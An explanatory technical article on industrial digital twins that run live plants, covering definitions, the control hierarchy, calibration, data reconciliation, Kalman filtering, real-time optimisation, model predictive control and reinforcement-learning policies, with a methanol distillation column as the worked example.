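# Digital twins that run live industrial plants: how the control loop works, how it fails, and who oversees and answers for it

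## What a digital twin is and where it sits in plant control

An industrial digital twin is a computer model of a specific piece of equipment or a whole plant, which software updates with sensor data to match the real thing. Engineers use twins to monitor equipment, test changes before making them and train staff. In some plants, the twin also helps run the equipment. An optimiser, a program that searches for the most profitable operating point, uses the twin to calculate new targets and sends them to the plant without a person approving each one.

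A distillation column, for example, is a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling point, in this case methanol from water. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom. Methanol-rich vapour rises and condenses at the top, and part of the condensed liquid, the reflux, runs back down to improve the separation. Skogestad's *Plantwide process control*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives typical limits of at most 1% water in the methanol and at most 5% methanol in the water that leaves at the bottom. More steam recovers more methanol from that water to sell, but steam costs money. The most profitable steam flow balances the value of the extra methanol against the cost of the steam, so it shifts whenever the feed or the price of steam changes.

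Suppose the feed becomes richer in methanol. Instruments on the column detect the change, and software adjusts the twin until its calculated temperatures and compositions match the measured ones. The optimiser then tries different steam flows on the twin, discards those that would break a purity limit, and arrives at, say, 10.4 tonnes an hour instead of 10.0. It writes that number into the plant's control system as a new set-point, the target value a controller is set to hold. A simple flow controller opens the steam valve until the flow meter reads 10.4. The column settles, the instruments measure the result, and the cycle repeats without needing operator input.

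### Model, shadow and twin

Definitions of "digital twin" differ on how much of this loop must be automatic. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the published work by whether data pass automatically between the equipment and its digital copy. An engineer who types yesterday's readings into a simulation of the column and later carries the answer back to the control room is using a digital model. If the readings arrive automatically but a person must act on the result, the copy is a digital shadow. It is a digital twin only if data flow automatically in both directions. They found little literature on twins in this strict sense and more on models and shadows.

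The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter from a consensus report by US scientists and engineers, defines a twin differently. It requires a twin to take in data from its physical counterpart, predict beyond the data it has, and inform decisions. Information must flow both ways, but a person may relay the twin's output to the plant. A column model that only recommends a steam flow is therefore a shadow under the 2018 scheme and a twin under the 2024 definition.

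Dixon (2026) is even more permissive in *Defining Digital Twin*, an article for the trade site Automation.com. He requires that the model behave like the real equipment, that data from the equipment keep it accurate, and that information from it affect the equipment in some way. A training simulator or a single control loop can qualify. He objects to a definition that requires an automatic link back to the plant, because he thinks it dangerous to connect a self-adapting model to valves and motors with nobody in between, and he knows of no installation where a person doesn't approve the model first. But once a person has approved the model, his account allows the software to act by itself. He counts as a twin, for example, a long-established kind of predictive controller that moves the process every few seconds or minutes without anyone approving the moves.

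In practice, people use the term more loosely than any of these definitions allow. Patra (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Digital Twin for Dynamic Tray-Wise Modeling of Distillation Columns*, uses it for a neural network trained on 961 synthetic data points from eight hours of simulated operation, with no physical column involved. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) applies it to a calibrated model of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling plant, which the researchers run offline on historical data while the real pumps stay at fixed speeds. Both are digital models in Kritzinger's terms. Vendors use the term even more loosely. TwinThread, which sells industrial AI software, counts more than a million digital twins among its deployments, with roughly fifty sensors each, but the figure doesn't show how many of them ever write anything to a machine.

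In *Digital twins in manufacturing*, Villegas, Macchi and Polenghi trace misaligned expectations among industrial adopters to the lack of an agreed definition of a digital twin. Dixon blames the same confusion for failed investments, including a $12 million platform that a port authority in Southeast Asia abandoned after 18 months. For a plant that runs on live data, a plain description of who or what changes the set-point matters more than the label.

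### The control hierarchy

An optimiser that changes set-points joins a control system that already has several layers, each slower than the one beneath it. Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, and Control Engineering's *Advanced process control and real-time optimization* describe much the same arrangement. From the bottom up, with the methanol column as the example:

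| Layer | What it does | In the column | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and valves | Measure the process and act on it | Steam flow meter, steam valve | Under a second |
| PID controllers | Hold one measurement each at its set-point, correcting in proportion to the present, accumulated and changing error | Move the valve to hold the steam flow | Seconds |
| Model predictive control (MPC) | Predicts the next minutes or hours and picks the best sequence of moves within limits | Moves steam and reflux together to hold both purities | Minutes |
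| Real-time optimisation (RTO) | Recalculates the most profitable operating point from an updated plant model | Chooses how much methanol to leave in the water | Hours |
| Planning and scheduling | Decides what the site makes and when | Fixes this week's methanol output | Days to months |

The distributed control system (DCS) is the plant's main set of control computers, through which control-room operators and software act on the equipment. It isn't in the table because much of what the table lists runs on it, usually including the PID loops and often the layer above them.

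MPC earns its place where variables interfere with one another. Steam and reflux each affect the purity at both ends of the column, so two independent loops can end up working against each other. An MPC controller plans a whole sequence of moves for both, carries out only the first, measures again and plans afresh. RTO works on money. Skogestad writes its objective as a running cost,

J = p_F·F − p_P·P + p_Q·Q,

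where F is the feed, P the product and Q the energy used, each multiplied by its price. The optimiser looks for the set-points that make J as small as the plant's limits allow. Its model usually describes the steady state, the plant after everything has settled, and takes in detailed physics. The MPC layer typically uses a simpler linear model that engineers have fitted to tests on the plant, because it has to follow how the process moves from minute to minute.

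A twin that chooses operating targets normally belongs to the RTO layer. In the opening example it wrote straight to the steam flow controller, but in a plant with MPC it would more often set a purity target and let the layer below control the steam. One large optimiser could in theory do all of this at once, and better, but Skogestad advises against it because it would need a detailed dynamic model of everything, respond slowly and cope badly with errors in that model. Separate layers work as long as each is much slower than the one beneath it; if their speeds are too close, the layers interfere with each other.

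The safety instrumented system (SIS) is outside the hierarchy. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement reaches a danger limit, regardless of the last set-point the optimiser sent.

Few plants have every layer. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) cites one vendor with more than 1,000 installations of model predictive control (MPC), but Skogestad finds them concentrated in refineries and petrochemical plants. He remarks of MPC and real-time optimisation that "the expected growth never came". He also notes that most of industry has no separate optimisation layer. People there choose the economic targets by hand, or the control layer sets them using simple rules that engineers have built in.

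### Advisory mode and closed loop

The same twin and optimiser can be connected to a plant in different ways. In advisory mode, the software recommends a set-point and a control-room operator decides whether to enter it. In closed loop, the software writes set-points or valve positions to the plant without anyone approving each change. In simulation, the model runs with no live connection back to the equipment and is used for training or for testing ideas.

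A closed loop can run supervised or unattended. In a supervised loop, a control-room operator watches the optimiser and can override it or switch it off. In an unattended loop, the optimiser changes set-points while nobody is watching, and staff review the results later. *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, a sponsored post by itotinsider, describes advanced control running day and night on thousands of units, with people able to override it, and some plants that let it optimise overnight and review its work in the morning. It names none of those plants, so the extent of unattended running is hard to judge. The wiring may be identical in both cases, and a supervised loop can become unattended simply because its operator is busy with an alarm elsewhere.

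An installation often passes through several of these modes. Control Engineering describes a commissioning sequence in which engineers first test the controller with its outputs disconnected, then let it advise, and only then switch it to automatic. Some products are designed to stay in one mode. A brochure from the plant builder thyssenkrupp Uhde, for example, lists an open-loop AI assistant and a closed-loop AI controller separately. A recent project at the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE comes close to advisory mode. Researchers fitted a twin to data from more than 5,000 operating hours of a small plant at the Duisburg steelworks, used an algorithm to search it for more productive operating points, and could then try the suggestions on the plant.

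Most industrial AI still only observes and predicts, according to a post on itotinsider. The claim has some credibility because the post's sponsor, TwinThread, sells software for closing the loop.

### The name and the practice

Michael Grieves, a specialist in managing products through their working life, presented the concept of a digital twin to a manufacturing engineers' forum in October 2002 without naming it. Grieves (2019) recounts in *Virtually Intelligent Product Systems* that it became the Mirrored Spaces Model, then the Information Mirroring Model, and finally the Digital Twin, a term coined by John Vickers of NASA. The National Academies date the term to NASA's technology planning around 2010. NASA traces the idea to the simulators its engineers used after the oxygen tank explosion on Apollo 13, though it applies the label in hindsight.

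Process plants came to the practice much earlier and by another route. Freilich's *Process Computer Control Concepts* (1959) describes a 1956 experiment in which engineers linked a DuPont chemical process at Niagara Falls by telephone line to a computer in Philadelphia. The computer used about ten measurements from the plant to calculate yields and material balances. Freilich called such results "operating guides". A person read them and reset the controllers, which is effectively advisory mode. He contrasted this with "automatic optimization", where the computer changes the set-points itself.

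That step came in March 1959, when an RW-300 computer took over a unit that turns propylene into gasoline at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Pitt, in *Taking a Look Back at Control*, reports that it recalculated every hour, adjusted 19 parameters, raised conversion from 80% to 91% and paid back its $98,000 price in less than three years. Two months earlier, Phister, the head of engineering at the computer's maker, had published the method in *How To Plan Computer Control* (1959). He starts from an equation that sets profit equal to the value of the products minus the cost of raw materials and operation. He adds the limits of the equipment, such as the highest pressure a reactor can stand, and has the computer solve for the best set-points at intervals of two minutes to an hour. This is the RTO objective with the sign reversed. Phister also wanted the set-points to freeze if the computer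 dropped out, and staff to keep practising conventional control, since they might need it only every couple of months.

Freilich also mentions researchers at the Case Institute who wanted to find out whether a computer could update its model by changing its own equations until they matched the process. Sun Oil was preparing to try several computers in turn on a full-size column that separated two forms of butane.

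Computers spread quickly after that. In 1962 the British chemical company ICI used one to control 90 valves directly at a soda ash works, and by 1965 the United States had about 400 process control computers. The change could unsettle people who were used to turning the knobs themselves. In *We’ve Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), an engineer recalls being "a bit spooked" when he first entered a mill control room controlled by an IBM 1800 computer and saw the set-point knobs rotate on their own. The first distributed control system (DCS) appeared in 1975. Model predictive control (MPC) also arrived in the 1970s and was common in refining and petrochemicals by the end of the 1980s.

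### Learned models, trained policies and agents

Closed-loop optimisation against a process model is thus more than sixty years old. The newer developments are in how the model is built and how the software reaches a decision. Engineers used to write the equations or fit simple curves to plant tests. They can now train a neural network on operating data, or on a mix of data and physical laws, as Patra does. This is a change of degree, since neural networks became popular in process control in the 1990s, according to Pitt.

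Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the decision step by doing the search in advance, whereas an RTO program searches for the best operating point each time it runs. An RL program makes a very large number of trial moves, usually on a simulator of the plant, and receives a reward for good results. From these trials it learns a policy, a rule that turns current measurements directly into set-points. AVEVA's *How to boost your plant productivity safety and sustainability* (2025), a slide deck from an industrial software vendor, sets up a simulated column this way, where the AI can change the reflux controller's set-point, among other actions.

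Skogestad is sceptical of machine learning for plant control because, he argues, it needs a great deal of data, and a plant has none until it has been running for some time. A simulator can supply years of operating data, including upsets that no company would cause on purpose. But a policy trained on a simulator also learns the simulator's errors, so the accuracy of the twin matters even more than it does for a conventional optimiser.

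The newest candidates are AI agents, programs that choose their own sequence of steps towards a goal. Like the learned optimisers before them, they sit above the existing control hierarchy and leave its lower layers in place. The vendor Imubit describes its learned optimiser as working above existing advanced control, within limits that plant engineers set. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) puts agents in the supervisory layer of a 40-stage distillation column, behind a gate that checks their actions, and keeps the basic level controllers the same in all four configurations it compares. The column is a demanding test because its two purity loops interact strongly, measuring about 36 on a standard scale where 1 means that the loops do not disturb each other. The column is simulated, so the agents' mistakes had no physical consequences.

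## Building the twin and calibrating it to plant data

Before an optimiser can search for a better steam flow, engineers have to build a model of the column and fit it to the real one. Much of the effort goes into the data. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), written by a team from a Canadian refinery, two universities and two control companies, cites practitioners who found that preparing the data can take longer than building the model. *AI-ready digital twin for mineral processing plants* (Bascur, 2026) describes the same difficulty in copper production, where plants have enough data but turn too little of it into validated information about the process.

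### From the instrument to the model

A temperature sensor on one of the column's trays produces a weak electrical signal. A transmitter next to it converts the signal into a reading and sends it over the control network to the distributed control system (DCS), which must receive it within about a second. The DCS passes a copy to the historian, the plant's time-series database, which stores each signal under its own name, or tag. Engineers build the twin from the historian's records. The running twin takes live values from the historian or directly from the DCS.

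The stored numbers can differ from what the instrument measured. To save disk space, many historians used to keep a reading only if it departed far enough from the recent trend, then filled the gaps with straight lines when the data was retrieved. Many plants have since switched this compression off, but as Siang and colleagues note, a dataset that spans several years may still include compressed stretches. Interpolation can also mislead when an engineer requests hourly values for a sample the laboratory analyses once a week, because the historian returns 168 values for each week, only one of which was measured. A tag that looks like a raw signal may also hold a value that the DCS has filtered or clipped.

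Engineers then have to attach each tag to the right place in the model. Two temperature tags from the same machine can look equally plausible, and a wrong choice may go unnoticed for weeks. In *FacProcessTwin*, Pulse, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model makes this mistake. They gave it the written procedures for 16 production processes at an Australian food manufacturer and had it build a twin of each and connect the live tags. When it worked in a single pass, it silently attached 75% of the ambiguous tags to the wrong step. A version that stopped to ask a person made no such errors, though that result follows largely from its design.

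Readings must also line up in time. A flow meter may report every second, an online analyser every ten minutes and the laboratory once a shift. Material also takes time to move through the plant. If a change in the feed takes half an hour to reach the bottom of the column, a bottom sample from 10:00 belongs with the feed reading from 9:30. Engineers shift and average the signals so that each row of the dataset describes the same material.

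Next they remove readings that can't be right. A common rule discards any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, but it works badly on equipment with several operating modes. If the air flow to a furnace spends half its time near 40 and half near 100, the mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 30, so the rule accepts anything from −20 to 160, including a reading of 150 that the furnace never produces. Siang and colleagues suggest calculating the limits over a moving time window, so that they change with the operating mode. They also warn against removing shutdowns by deleting all readings taken at low feed rates, because that deletes upsets and instrument faults too.

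A steady-state model, the usual kind in real-time optimisation (RTO), also needs its data filtered for steadiness. While the column is still settling, material builds up inside it or drains away. Fitting the model to data from that period would give wrong parameters, because the model assumes that the amount of material in the column is constant. One test for steadiness, the R-statistic, compares two estimates of the noise in a signal. The first is based on how far readings stray from their recent average, and the second on how much each reading differs from the one before. The ratio of the first estimate to the second is close to 1 when the signal is steady. It rises during a slow climb, because the readings pull away from their average while neighbouring readings stay close together.

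*From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021) describes the steady-state detector as a switch that lets data through to the model only while the plant is steady, and assumes that the detector never errs. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) report in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* that such algorithms are fragile in practice and need careful tuning. Waiting for steady state also limits how often a plant can update its model, so some newer methods fit the steady-state model to data from the transitions instead. For a dynamic model, the transitions provide the useful data, and engineers cut out the long stretches in which nothing changes.

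### Laboratory samples and soft sensors

Often no instrument continuously measures the quantity that matters most. A distillation column may have twenty or thirty trays, and Patra points out that composition sensors on all of them would cost too much and be hard to maintain in hot, corrosive conditions. Control-room operators usually see a few temperatures and pressures, and perhaps the composition at the top and bottom.

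A soft sensor calculates the missing quantity from the available readings. At atmospheric pressure methanol boils at about 65°C and water at 100°C, so a lower temperature near the bottom of the column means more methanol in the water. Pressure shifts both boiling points, so engineers correct the temperature reading for pressure. They then fit a formula to pairs of corrected temperatures and laboratory results, and the soft sensor can use it to estimate the methanol content every minute between samples. Virtual flow meters estimate the output of individual oil wells in much the same way.

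*From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) distinguishes soft sensors that combine readings with a simplified physical model from those that learn the relation entirely from data. The learned kind depends on laboratory results, which are scarce. With few samples and many inputs, a flexible model can overfit, meaning that it matches the noise in the data. Models that use spectrometer readings are especially prone to this because each reading contains a long series of numbers. *Automated feature-region selection for soft-sensor development from spectral-like measurements* (2026) reduces the risk by keeping only the informative regions of the signal and testing combinations of them on data withheld from training. Siang and colleagues mention that each input also adds a point of failure in a live plant, which is another reason to use few of them.

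### Physics-based, data-driven and grey-box models

A physics-based model of the column uses equations to describe each tray. Whatever flows in must flow out or accumulate, the heat must balance, and thermodynamics determines how methanol divides between liquid and vapour. Engineers only have to fit a few numbers, such as how close each tray comes to an ideal separation. Because the equations hold in general, the model can give sensible predictions for conditions in which the plant has never run. But writing them takes a great deal of expertise, and the model's accuracy depends on its assumptions. Dake and colleagues note that engineers rarely know from first principles how fast the reactions in a reactor proceed.

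A data-driven model, such as a neural network, needs much less process knowledge. But an ordinary network doesn't enforce the mass balance, so it may predict that more methanol leaves the column than enters it, and its errors grow quickly outside the range of its training data. More records don't necessarily help, because operators try to keep continuous plants at steady state, and years of data may cover very few distinct conditions. Siang and colleagues repeat an old description of such datasets as "data-rich but information-poor".

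A grey-box or hybrid model combines physical equations with learned parts. Dake and colleagues built one for a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate: they kept the mass balances and let neural networks supply only the reaction rates. Patra's column model takes a different approach. It is a neural network that training penalises for breaking physical laws, with a score of the general form

L = λ_d·L_data + λ_f·L_physics,

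where L_data measures the mismatch with the data, L_physics measures how badly the outputs violate the equations, and the two λ factors set their relative weight. Its error in predicting composition was 44.6% lower than that of the best purely data-driven rival, all on simulated data. A penalty discourages violations without ruling them out, whereas mass balances written into the model hold exactly. Either way, the physics has to be right. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, warn in their November 2026 review that built-in equations can hinder a model from adapting when they leave out something that matters in the real equipment.

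The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) recommends choosing a model to suit the decision. A largely empirical model may be enough where data are plentiful and decisions stay within the range of those data, as with a fleet of aircraft engines. A twin that must predict beyond its data has to rely more on physical equations. Optimisation often requires such predictions, because its purpose is to find operating points that the plant hasn't tried.

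### COMPAS: a million simulations and a dashboard

Evonik Oxeno, part of the German chemical group Evonik, makes the chemical raw material 1-butene from mixtures of four-carbon hydrocarbons. Many of the molecules in these mixtures are so similar that separating them takes a lot of energy. Such plants often purify the product more than the specification requires, as a safety margin against changes in the feed. A detailed simulation could show how much of that margin is unnecessary, but it can take hours to run.

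Evonik described its COMPAS project in its own magazine in November 2026. The engineers first built a simulation from physical models and measured material properties, and validated it against operating data. They then ran it for more than one million operating scenarios, because the plant's records cover only a fraction of the conditions that can occur. Finally, they trained AI models on the results to serve as surrogates, fast stand-ins that reproduce the simulation in fractions of a second.

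COMPAS continuously processes current plant data and within seconds recommends an efficient way to run the plant, which it displays on a dashboard. People decide whether to follow the recommendation, so COMPAS works in advisory mode. That would make it a digital shadow in Kritzinger's scheme, though Evonik calls it a kind of digital twin.

The system is in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. In the first applications, specific steam consumption, the steam used per tonne of product, fell by about 6%, and CO2 emissions fell by more than 8.8%. The team sees long-term potential for savings of 9 to 18%. The company reported these figures in its own article, without stating the comparison period or how it allowed for changes in feed and output. The reductions also depended on the judgement of the people who acted on the software's advice, so they don't show what it would achieve in closed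 loop.

Like a policy trained on a simulator, a surrogate inherits the simulator's errors, so everything in COMPAS depends on the check against the real plant. Generating the training data can also take a lot of computation, and the National Academies complain that many papers on surrogates don't report how much.

### Reconciling measurements that disagree

Plant measurements generally contradict one another. Suppose a pipe splits in two, and the meters show 100 tonnes an hour going in, and 61 and 42 coming out. In steady flow, 103 tonnes can't leave if only 100 enter, so a model that obeys the mass balance can't match all three readings. Data reconciliation finds the smallest corrections that make the readings consistent.

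Write y_i for each reading, x_i for its reconciled value and σ_i² for the variance of the meter's random error. The task is to

minimise Σ (x_i − y_i)² / σ_i², subject to x₁ = x₂ + x₃.

Dividing by the variance means that a precise meter's reading moves less than an imprecise one's. Now let c_i = x_i − y_i be the correction to each reading. The balance requires 100 + c₁ = (61 + c₂) + (42 + c₃), which simplifies to c₁ − c₂ − c₃ = 3. If the variances are equal, it is enough to minimise c₁² + c₂² + c₃² under that condition. The standard method adds the condition to the sum with an unknown multiplier λ:

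L = c₁² + c₂² + c₃² − 2λ(c₁ − c₂ − c₃ − 3).

Setting the derivative with respect to each correction to zero gives c₁ = λ, c₂ = −λ and c₃ = −λ. Substituting these into the balance gives 3λ = 3, so λ = 1, and the reconciled flows are 101, 60 and 41. The squared corrections add up to 3. Correcting only the inlet reading would give flows of 103, 61 and 42, and a squared correction of 9.

If the inlet meter's variance were four times that of the others, it would take more of the correction, and the result would be 102, 60.5 and 41.5. For a whole plant, engineers write all the linear balances as A·x = 0 and collect the variances in a matrix V. The same derivation then gives

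x = y − V·Aᵀ·(A·V·Aᵀ)⁻¹·A·y.

Reconciled values are also more precise than the raw ones. In the equal-variance example, if the errors are independent, the error variance of each flow falls by a third.

Reconciliation assumes that the errors are random. If one meter is consistently wrong, the method spreads its error over the others. Suppose the true flows are 100, 60 and 40, but the last meter reads 52. The method returns 104, 56 and 48, which makes two accurate readings wrong. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) describes the usual defence, which is to find such gross errors with statistical tests and eliminate them. The tests need redundant measurements. The single balance in this example can show that there is an error, but finding the faulty reading takes another meter or balance.

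### Fitting the parameters

With consistent data, engineers can estimate the model's unknown parameters. They choose the set θ that minimises

Σ (y_i − ŷ_i(θ))² / σ_i²,

where ŷ_i(θ) is the model's prediction for measurement i. For the column, θ might contain the efficiency of the trays and the heat lost through the walls. Since this is also a least-squares problem, it is possible to reconcile the data and fit the parameters in one calculation. *A nested loop for simultaneous model topology screening, parameters estimation, and identification* (2022) does so for a chromatographic separation unit.

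A close fit doesn't mean that the parameters are right. Take a reaction whose rate depends on temperature as

r = k·e^(−E/RT),

where T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant, and k and E are unknown. If the reactor has always run at 150°C, the data determine only r, and for any value of E there is a k that reproduces it. An engineer could choose E = 50 kilojoules per mole or E = 80, and both would match every past reading equally well. At 160°C they disagree: with the lower value the reaction speeds up by 39%, and with the higher value by 69%. An optimiser that is considering a hotter reactor could reach quite different conclusions from the two models, and the plant's records can't settle which is correct.

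Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed. According to the National Academies, a calibration problem may have no solution, have several, or be so sensitive that a small error in the data causes a large error in the parameters. One remedy is to vary the temperature on purpose and collect data that separate the candidates, at some loss of production. Another is to use outside knowledge, such as a published range for E. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution that describes the parameter before the data come in. The answer depends more on the prior when the data are less informative.

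A twin's output may not match the plant's readings because a parameter is wrong, because its equations leave something out, or because a neural network had too little training data. Chen and colleagues point out that operating data alone may not be enough to tell these causes apart. If heat loss is the only parameter the software can adjust, it will adjust heat loss until the twin matches today's readings, even when the real cause of the mismatch is a faulty assumption about the feed.

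### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter updates the twin with each new measurement, so the twin can follow a changing plant without a slow refit from scratch. The filter maintains an estimate of the plant's state, meaning the quantities that describe the plant at a given moment, and a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty.

Each cycle begins with a prediction. The model moves the estimate forward to the time of the next measurement, and the variance grows because the model is imperfect. When the measurement y arrives, the filter corrects the prediction. For a single quantity that an instrument measures directly, the update is

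x_new = x_pred + K·(y − x_pred), with K = σ²_pred / (σ²_pred + σ²_meas).

K is the Kalman gain, the fraction of the gap between measurement and prediction that is added to the prediction. Suppose the model predicts 4.0% methanol in the water at the bottom of the column, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and an analyser reads 4.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4. Then K = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2, and the new estimate is 4.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 4.1%. Its variance is (1 − K) × 0.04 = 0.032, smaller than the model's 0.04 or the analyser's 0.16. The next prediction starts from 4.1%.

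With several quantities, the formula becomes x_new = x_pred + K·(y − H·x_pred), where K is now a matrix and H converts the state into the readings the instruments should show. Because the model links temperature and composition, a temperature reading can correct the estimated composition on trays that have no analyser. Engineers can also add uncertain parameters, such as tray efficiency, to the state so the filter re-estimates them as the equipment ages.

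The variances must be chosen carefully, because if σ²_meas is too small, the estimate jumps about with the noise, and if it is too large, the twin lags behind real changes. The basic filter also assumes a linear model and normally distributed errors. Chen and colleagues compare the alternatives. An extended Kalman filter handles moderate nonlinearity by treating the model as linear around the current estimate. Moving horizon estimation solves a new fitting problem over a window of recent data at each step, which takes more computing but can enforce limits, such as no negative concentrations. Full Bayesian calibration can represent uncertainty of any shape but can need thousands to millions of simulation runs, too many for a twin that must update frequently.

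### Verification, validation and uncertainty

The National Academies distinguish several kinds of check. Verification establishes whether the program solves its equations correctly, for example by comparing the column model's output with a simple case worked out by hand. Validation establishes how accurately the model represents the real plant for its intended use. The intended use matters because a column model that is accurate at today's steam flow may be good enough for monitoring but not for choosing a different steam flow. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the predictions could be and how much each source of error contributes.

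Engineers usually validate a model on data that they withheld from the fitting. If they withhold random minutes, the test is too easy, because the neighbouring minutes in the training data are almost identical. Withholding whole weeks with different feeds and set-points makes the test harder, but it still covers only conditions in which the plant has already run.

Dake and colleagues examined how much such tests prove. Because their vinyl acetate plant was itself a simulation, they could calculate its most profitable operating point exactly. They trained the hybrid model and a purely data-driven one on the plant's data. Both reproduced the measurements accurately, and retraining them from different random starting points barely changed the predictions, which would normally suggest low uncertainty. Yet the operating points the models identified as most profitable were far from the true optimum.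 A good fit to past data, even a repeatable one, therefore doesn't show that a model is safe to optimise with.

Standard measures of uncertainty have related limits. Comparing several retrained networks shows uncertainty about the model, which more data could reduce, but doesn't show the plant's own random variation. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a range that should contain, say, 90% of future readings. Its guarantee holds only if future readings are statistically like past ones, and they may not be when an optimiser moves the plant to new conditions.

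Equipment and sensors change, so validation has to continue after the twin goes live. This is harder than offline validation because engineers can design offline tests to cover the whole operating range, whereas live data cover only the conditions in which the plant is running. There is also no agreed level of error at which a model needs updating. Chen and colleagues observe that a model's average prediction error may have little to do with how well the control system performs. In a 2024 pilot at a refinery that processes 400,000 barrels a day, software scored each twin on its deviation from plant data, the quality of those data and its calibration history, and started a recalibration when the score crossed a threshold. PTQ (2026), a refining trade magazine, describes the pilot in an article that promotes the software and lists only projected benefits.

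A recalibrated model can also be worse than the one it replaces. According to Chen and colleagues, most existing approaches either stop the machine to check an update or deploy it on the assumption that it is an improvement. They describe a safer arrangement in which one copy of the model keeps serving the optimiser while software updates a second, idle copy and tests it on new operating data. The second copy takes over only if it passes, but the test covers only the conditions in which the plant was running at the time.

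## How set-points are computed and sent to the plant

A calibrated twin can predict how the column will behave at a given steam flow. Real-time optimisation (RTO), model predictive control (MPC) or a policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL) then computes which flow to use. Whichever method a plant uses, the result should pass several checks before it moves a valve.

### Real-time optimisation

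An RTO cycle runs every few hours or days, or sooner if a price or the feed changes. The software waits for the plant to settle, reconciles the measurements and updates the model's parameters. It then solves a problem of the form

maximise P(x, u), subject to f(x, u) = 0, g(x, u) ≤ 0 and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max.

Here u is the set of quantities the software may choose, x is the state the plant would settle into, and P is the profit. The condition f(x, u) = 0 is the twin itself, with all flows balanced so that nothing accumulates. The condition g(x, u) ≤ 0 covers limits such as the 5% maximum for methanol in the water.

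Dake and colleagues work through such a problem for their simulated vinyl acetate plant. The optimiser chooses three feed rates, the share of gas to recycle and the reactor temperature. Feeding faster leaves the gases less time to react, but feeding slower makes less product. Recycling more gas improves the yield but uses more energy. The best compromise is to run the reactor at 427 K and recycle 57% of the gas, which makes a profit of $293 a second, or 7.4% of revenue. At that margin, a 3% error in predicted revenue changes the predicted profit by about 40%.

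The solver starts from a guess and adjusts u in directions that raise the profit. It can stop at a local optimum that isn't the best overall, so Dake and colleagues restarted it from many different guesses. They found only one optimum when they used the equations of the plant itself.

The software then sends the targets to the MPC layer or directly to PID controllers. The next cycle can't start until the plant has settled at those targets. Economic MPC avoids this wait by using one controller to predict how the plant moves and optimize profit. Dake and colleagues still prefer steady-state RTO where disturbances change slowly compared with the plant's settling time, because it needs less computation.

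### Model predictive control

An MPC controller works out how to reach a target. At each step, typically every minute or so, it starts from the latest measurements and chooses a sequence of moves over the next N steps, its horizon. For one measurement and one set-point, the usual form is to

minimise Σ q·(y_k − r)² + Σ w·(Δu_k)²,

where y_k is the predicted measurement at step k, r is its target and Δu_k is the change in the set-point. The weights q and w balance accuracy against smooth operation. The solution must obey the model and keep u, Δu and y within their limits.

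Suppose the water at the bottom of the column contains 1 percentage point more methanol than the target, and each extra tonne of steam an hour removes 1 point by the next step. With a horizon of two steps and equal weights, the controller minimises

(1 − a)² + (1 − a − b)² + a² + b²,

where a and b are the two increases in steam. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, so the excess should fall to 0.4 and then to 0.2.

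The controller sends only the first move, 0.6. If the feed becomes richer before the next analysis, that analysis might show an excess of 0.7 instead of 0.4. Repeating the calculation from 0.7 gives a move of 0.42, about twice the planned second move. If the controller had sent both moves at the start, the second would not have reflected the new measurement.

A limit that reduces one move also changes the rest of the plan. If the steam may rise by at most 0.5 tonnes an hour per step, the same calculation gives increases of 0.5 and then 0.25, so the second increase partly makes up for the reduction in the first. A disturbance can make it impossible to meet every purity limit, so engineers often let the controller exceed those limits at a large penalty in its calculation, but keep the valve limits strict.

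Real controllers handle many variables together, but with a linear model and squared terms the problem is quick to solve.

### A policy trained on the twin

To train an RL policy, engineers define a state, an action and a reward. For the column, the state could be the temperatures, flows and latest compositions, and the action a change in the steam set-point. The reward could be

r = profit − w·(excess over the purity limit).

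Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1, so earlier rewards count for more. After each round of trials on the twin, the program raises the probability of the actions that earned more reward.

If the penalty weight w is too small, the policy that earns the most reward may break the limit. This happens, for example, when exceeding the limit by 0.1 percentage points saves $20 an hour in steam and adds only $10 in penalties. If w is very large, the policy may stay so far from the limit that it wastes steam. Even a well-chosen penalty discourages violations only in the situations that training covered.

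After training, engineers normally freeze the policy. On the plant, it is a fixed calculation that takes a fraction of a second.

### Yokogawa's FKDPP

Training becomes harder as the number of valves grows. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) in 2018, according to Yokogawa's (2022) announcement of a 35-day test on a real distillation column.

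"Factorial" means that the policy chooses each valve's move separately. Ten valves with five possible moves each can combine in almost 10 million ways, but separate choices leave only 50 options to evaluate. "Kernel" refers to a way of estimating a move's value from its results in similar situations, so the program needn't try every move in every state. "Dynamic policy programming" limits how far each round of training can change the policy. In simplified form, the update is

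π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s)·exp(η·Q(s, a)),

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, Q is the estimated long-term reward and η sets the speed of change. Suppose a policy is equally likely to open or close a valve, and η·Q is higher by 1 for opening. The probability of opening rises to 73% after one round and to 88% after another, if the estimates stay the same. A single misleading trial therefore can't overturn the policy.

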